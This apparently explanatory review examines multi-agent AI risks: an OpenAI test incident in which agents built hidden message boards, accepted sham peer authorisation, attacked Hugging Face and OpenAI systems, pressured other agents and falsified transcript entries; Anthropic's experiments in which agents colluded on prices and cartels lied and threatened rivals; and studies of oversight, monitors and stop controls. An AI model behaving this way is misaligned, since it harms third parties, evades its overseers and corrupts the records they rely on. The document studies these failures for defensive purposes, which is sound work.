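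The scoring software in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained their answers. But agents had read a paper about the test and told each other on the board that it would, and this false belief was one of the most influential there. Most of the agents already had the right answer and could have passed by handing it in. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make it seem legitimate, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

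Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

To trace a message, investigators need to know what each agent read as well as who sent messages to whom. Anderson points out that many agents may read the same website or codebase. A harmful message there could affect them all at once without passing from one agent to another.

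Research on stopping the spread is mixed. Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that the risk is currently easy to reduce, but the messages in their tests may be less persuasive than those that arise in real groups. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence through hidden associations in text, which would be much harder to filter out.

### Testing for collusion

Anthropic tested whether groups of three to eight agents would collude when selling goods in a simulated market. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, known as Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so prices should fall almost to cost.

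When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Agents might keep prices high without an agreement because undercutting the others can earn them less over time. Suppose four sellers each pay $10 for an item and charge $14. If 100 buyers divide evenly among them, each seller makes 25 × $4 = $100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $13 gets all the buyers and makes $300 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it makes nothing after that. Over more than three rounds, it earns more by keeping the price at $14. It can learn this from the public prices without exchanging messages with the other sellers.

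Banning private messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. But matching prices don't prove collusion, because competing sellers would also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices stayed when the agents couldn't communicate, so this part of the result is harder to interpret than the explicit agreement.

A better test would compare prices with costs when agents can send private messages, when they have only a public list, and when competitors' prices are hidden. If prices fall when agents can't see each other's prices, the list was probably helping to keep them high. A tester should also mix different models, since copies of one model may choose the same price just because they reason alike. Acting alike doesn't always help them. In another Anthropic game, where agents would have done best by continuing to cooperate,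 they all betrayed each other at the same time and all did worse.

Each new model needs a new test, because training can change how its agents behave. Anderson describes how Claude agents formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

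Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing. They also propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and lose it if an independent overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Collusion between an agent and its monitor can also defeat oversight. Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

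### Conduct in a group and alone

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles.

In ten tasks, the organisation was a consultancy that wrote proposals for clients. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, Countrywide Financial had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, from a collection in which misinformation was more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients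 to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as sending a patient home.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how closely the proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, it depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents.

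| Task | Business: Opus 4.1 | Business: Opus 4.5 | Ethics: Opus 4.1 | Ethics: Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better at business and worse on ethics in every setting. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap on those tasks. A language model gave the consultancy scores, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals. These raters gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

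Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the records. Dividing up the work left many agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, and these agents didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

Having agents review each other's work didn't solve the problem. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and didn't check whether a change conflicted with their own work. Changing the consultancy's size or structure made little difference either.

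With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better, but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Groups therefore don't always behave worse than single agents, but a group of copies of a well-behaved agent may still behave badly.

In the Hugging Face incident, some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. They ran experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing the test so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues report that a coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left, and that the recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on those agents.

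Many of these agents thought they had little to lose because they had seen answers they weren't supposed to have and believed the scoring software would fail them for it. One reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. But agents like this one could still have passed.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make them give in to pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of cooperation and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards agents for a shared result. OpenAI's account fits the last explanation best, since the company believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. These are still hypotheses. A direct test would compare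 models that had the same training except for the teamwork.

The incident is weaker evidence of how a group affects its members than the experiment by Shen and colleagues, because the agents that joined the board already differed from the rest. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined, and those that did often had impossible tasks and were trying to cheat before they joined. Some agents found the board but left because they considered the attack unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person through a compromised system. But of about 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

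### Who answers for the group and who can stop it

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, recommends that every agent have an identifiable person or organisation who answers for its actions, the process it carries out and the limits on what it may do. This doesn't fully settle who answers for a group, because some failures arise from the way agents interact and can't be traced to one of them. The power to stop a group depends on who governs it:

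| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A company's own agents | The organisation can stop them all |
| Several organisations with agreed rules | Agents in a shared marketplace | Each can stop its own, and the rules need to say who can stop the rest |
| No common authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Owners can stop only their own, though others can block them |

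Authority over every agent is no use if the people who have it don't know what is happening. OpenAI could have stopped all of its agents at any time. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff repaired an outage the agents had caused and accidentally erased the board in the process. The leaders responsible didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so they let the tests restart, and the agents soon built a new board. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July.

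OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but didn't use it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it uses now would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July but couldn't shut them down, and they went on attacking OpenAI's own systems for almost a week.

OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants software to eventually shut down severe cases automatically, since agents can do a lot in half an hour.

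Stopping one agent may not stop the work it started. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. By then, stopping the first agent would have achieved little. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each accept human correction and still form a group that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a stop command to reach every task that an agent has passed on. They also propose automatic limits that first slow a group down and, if necessary, pause it. An organisation can test its controls by stopping the lead agent in a drill and checking whether the others stop too.

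Working out afterwards who was responsible requires reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small ways. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents often made mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping records in a form that agents can't change, and linking every agent's identity to its legal owner. The link would also cover agents that other agents create, like the seventeen copies in the story by Arbel and colleagues.

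### Safer models or better shared rules

Some researchers think rules for how agents interact matter more than further improvements to each model. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue that making individual agents safer isn't enough. They call for neutral places to test agents from different companies together, and a "social contract" of rules for agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that even perfectly safe agents can fail because of how they are organised. Tomašev and colleagues add that the visible dealings between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning inside one very capable model. They would still require each agent to meet minimum safety standards.

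One argument for making models safer is that Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in two of the three settings without any change to the organisation. The Hugging Face attack might not have happened if most agents had refused, as a few did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

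But OpenAI also found that an agent's surroundings strongly affect its behavior. In a later test, its models' tendency to break into computer systems fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anderson warns of a trade-off in training, since agents trained to resist bad influences may cling to their goals and become harder for people to correct, while agents trained to defer to a team may be easier to draw into collusion.

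The better remedy depends on the failure. Safer models should help most when agents ignore objections or accept orders from those with no authority to give them. They help less with price collusion, where each agent may be doing what its owner asked. A developer could train a model to refuse to collude, but sellers who use it might earn less and switch to another model, so a rule against collusion must apply to every seller. On the open internet, where nobody can enforce such a rule, an owner's best protection is an agent that doesn't take orders from strangers.
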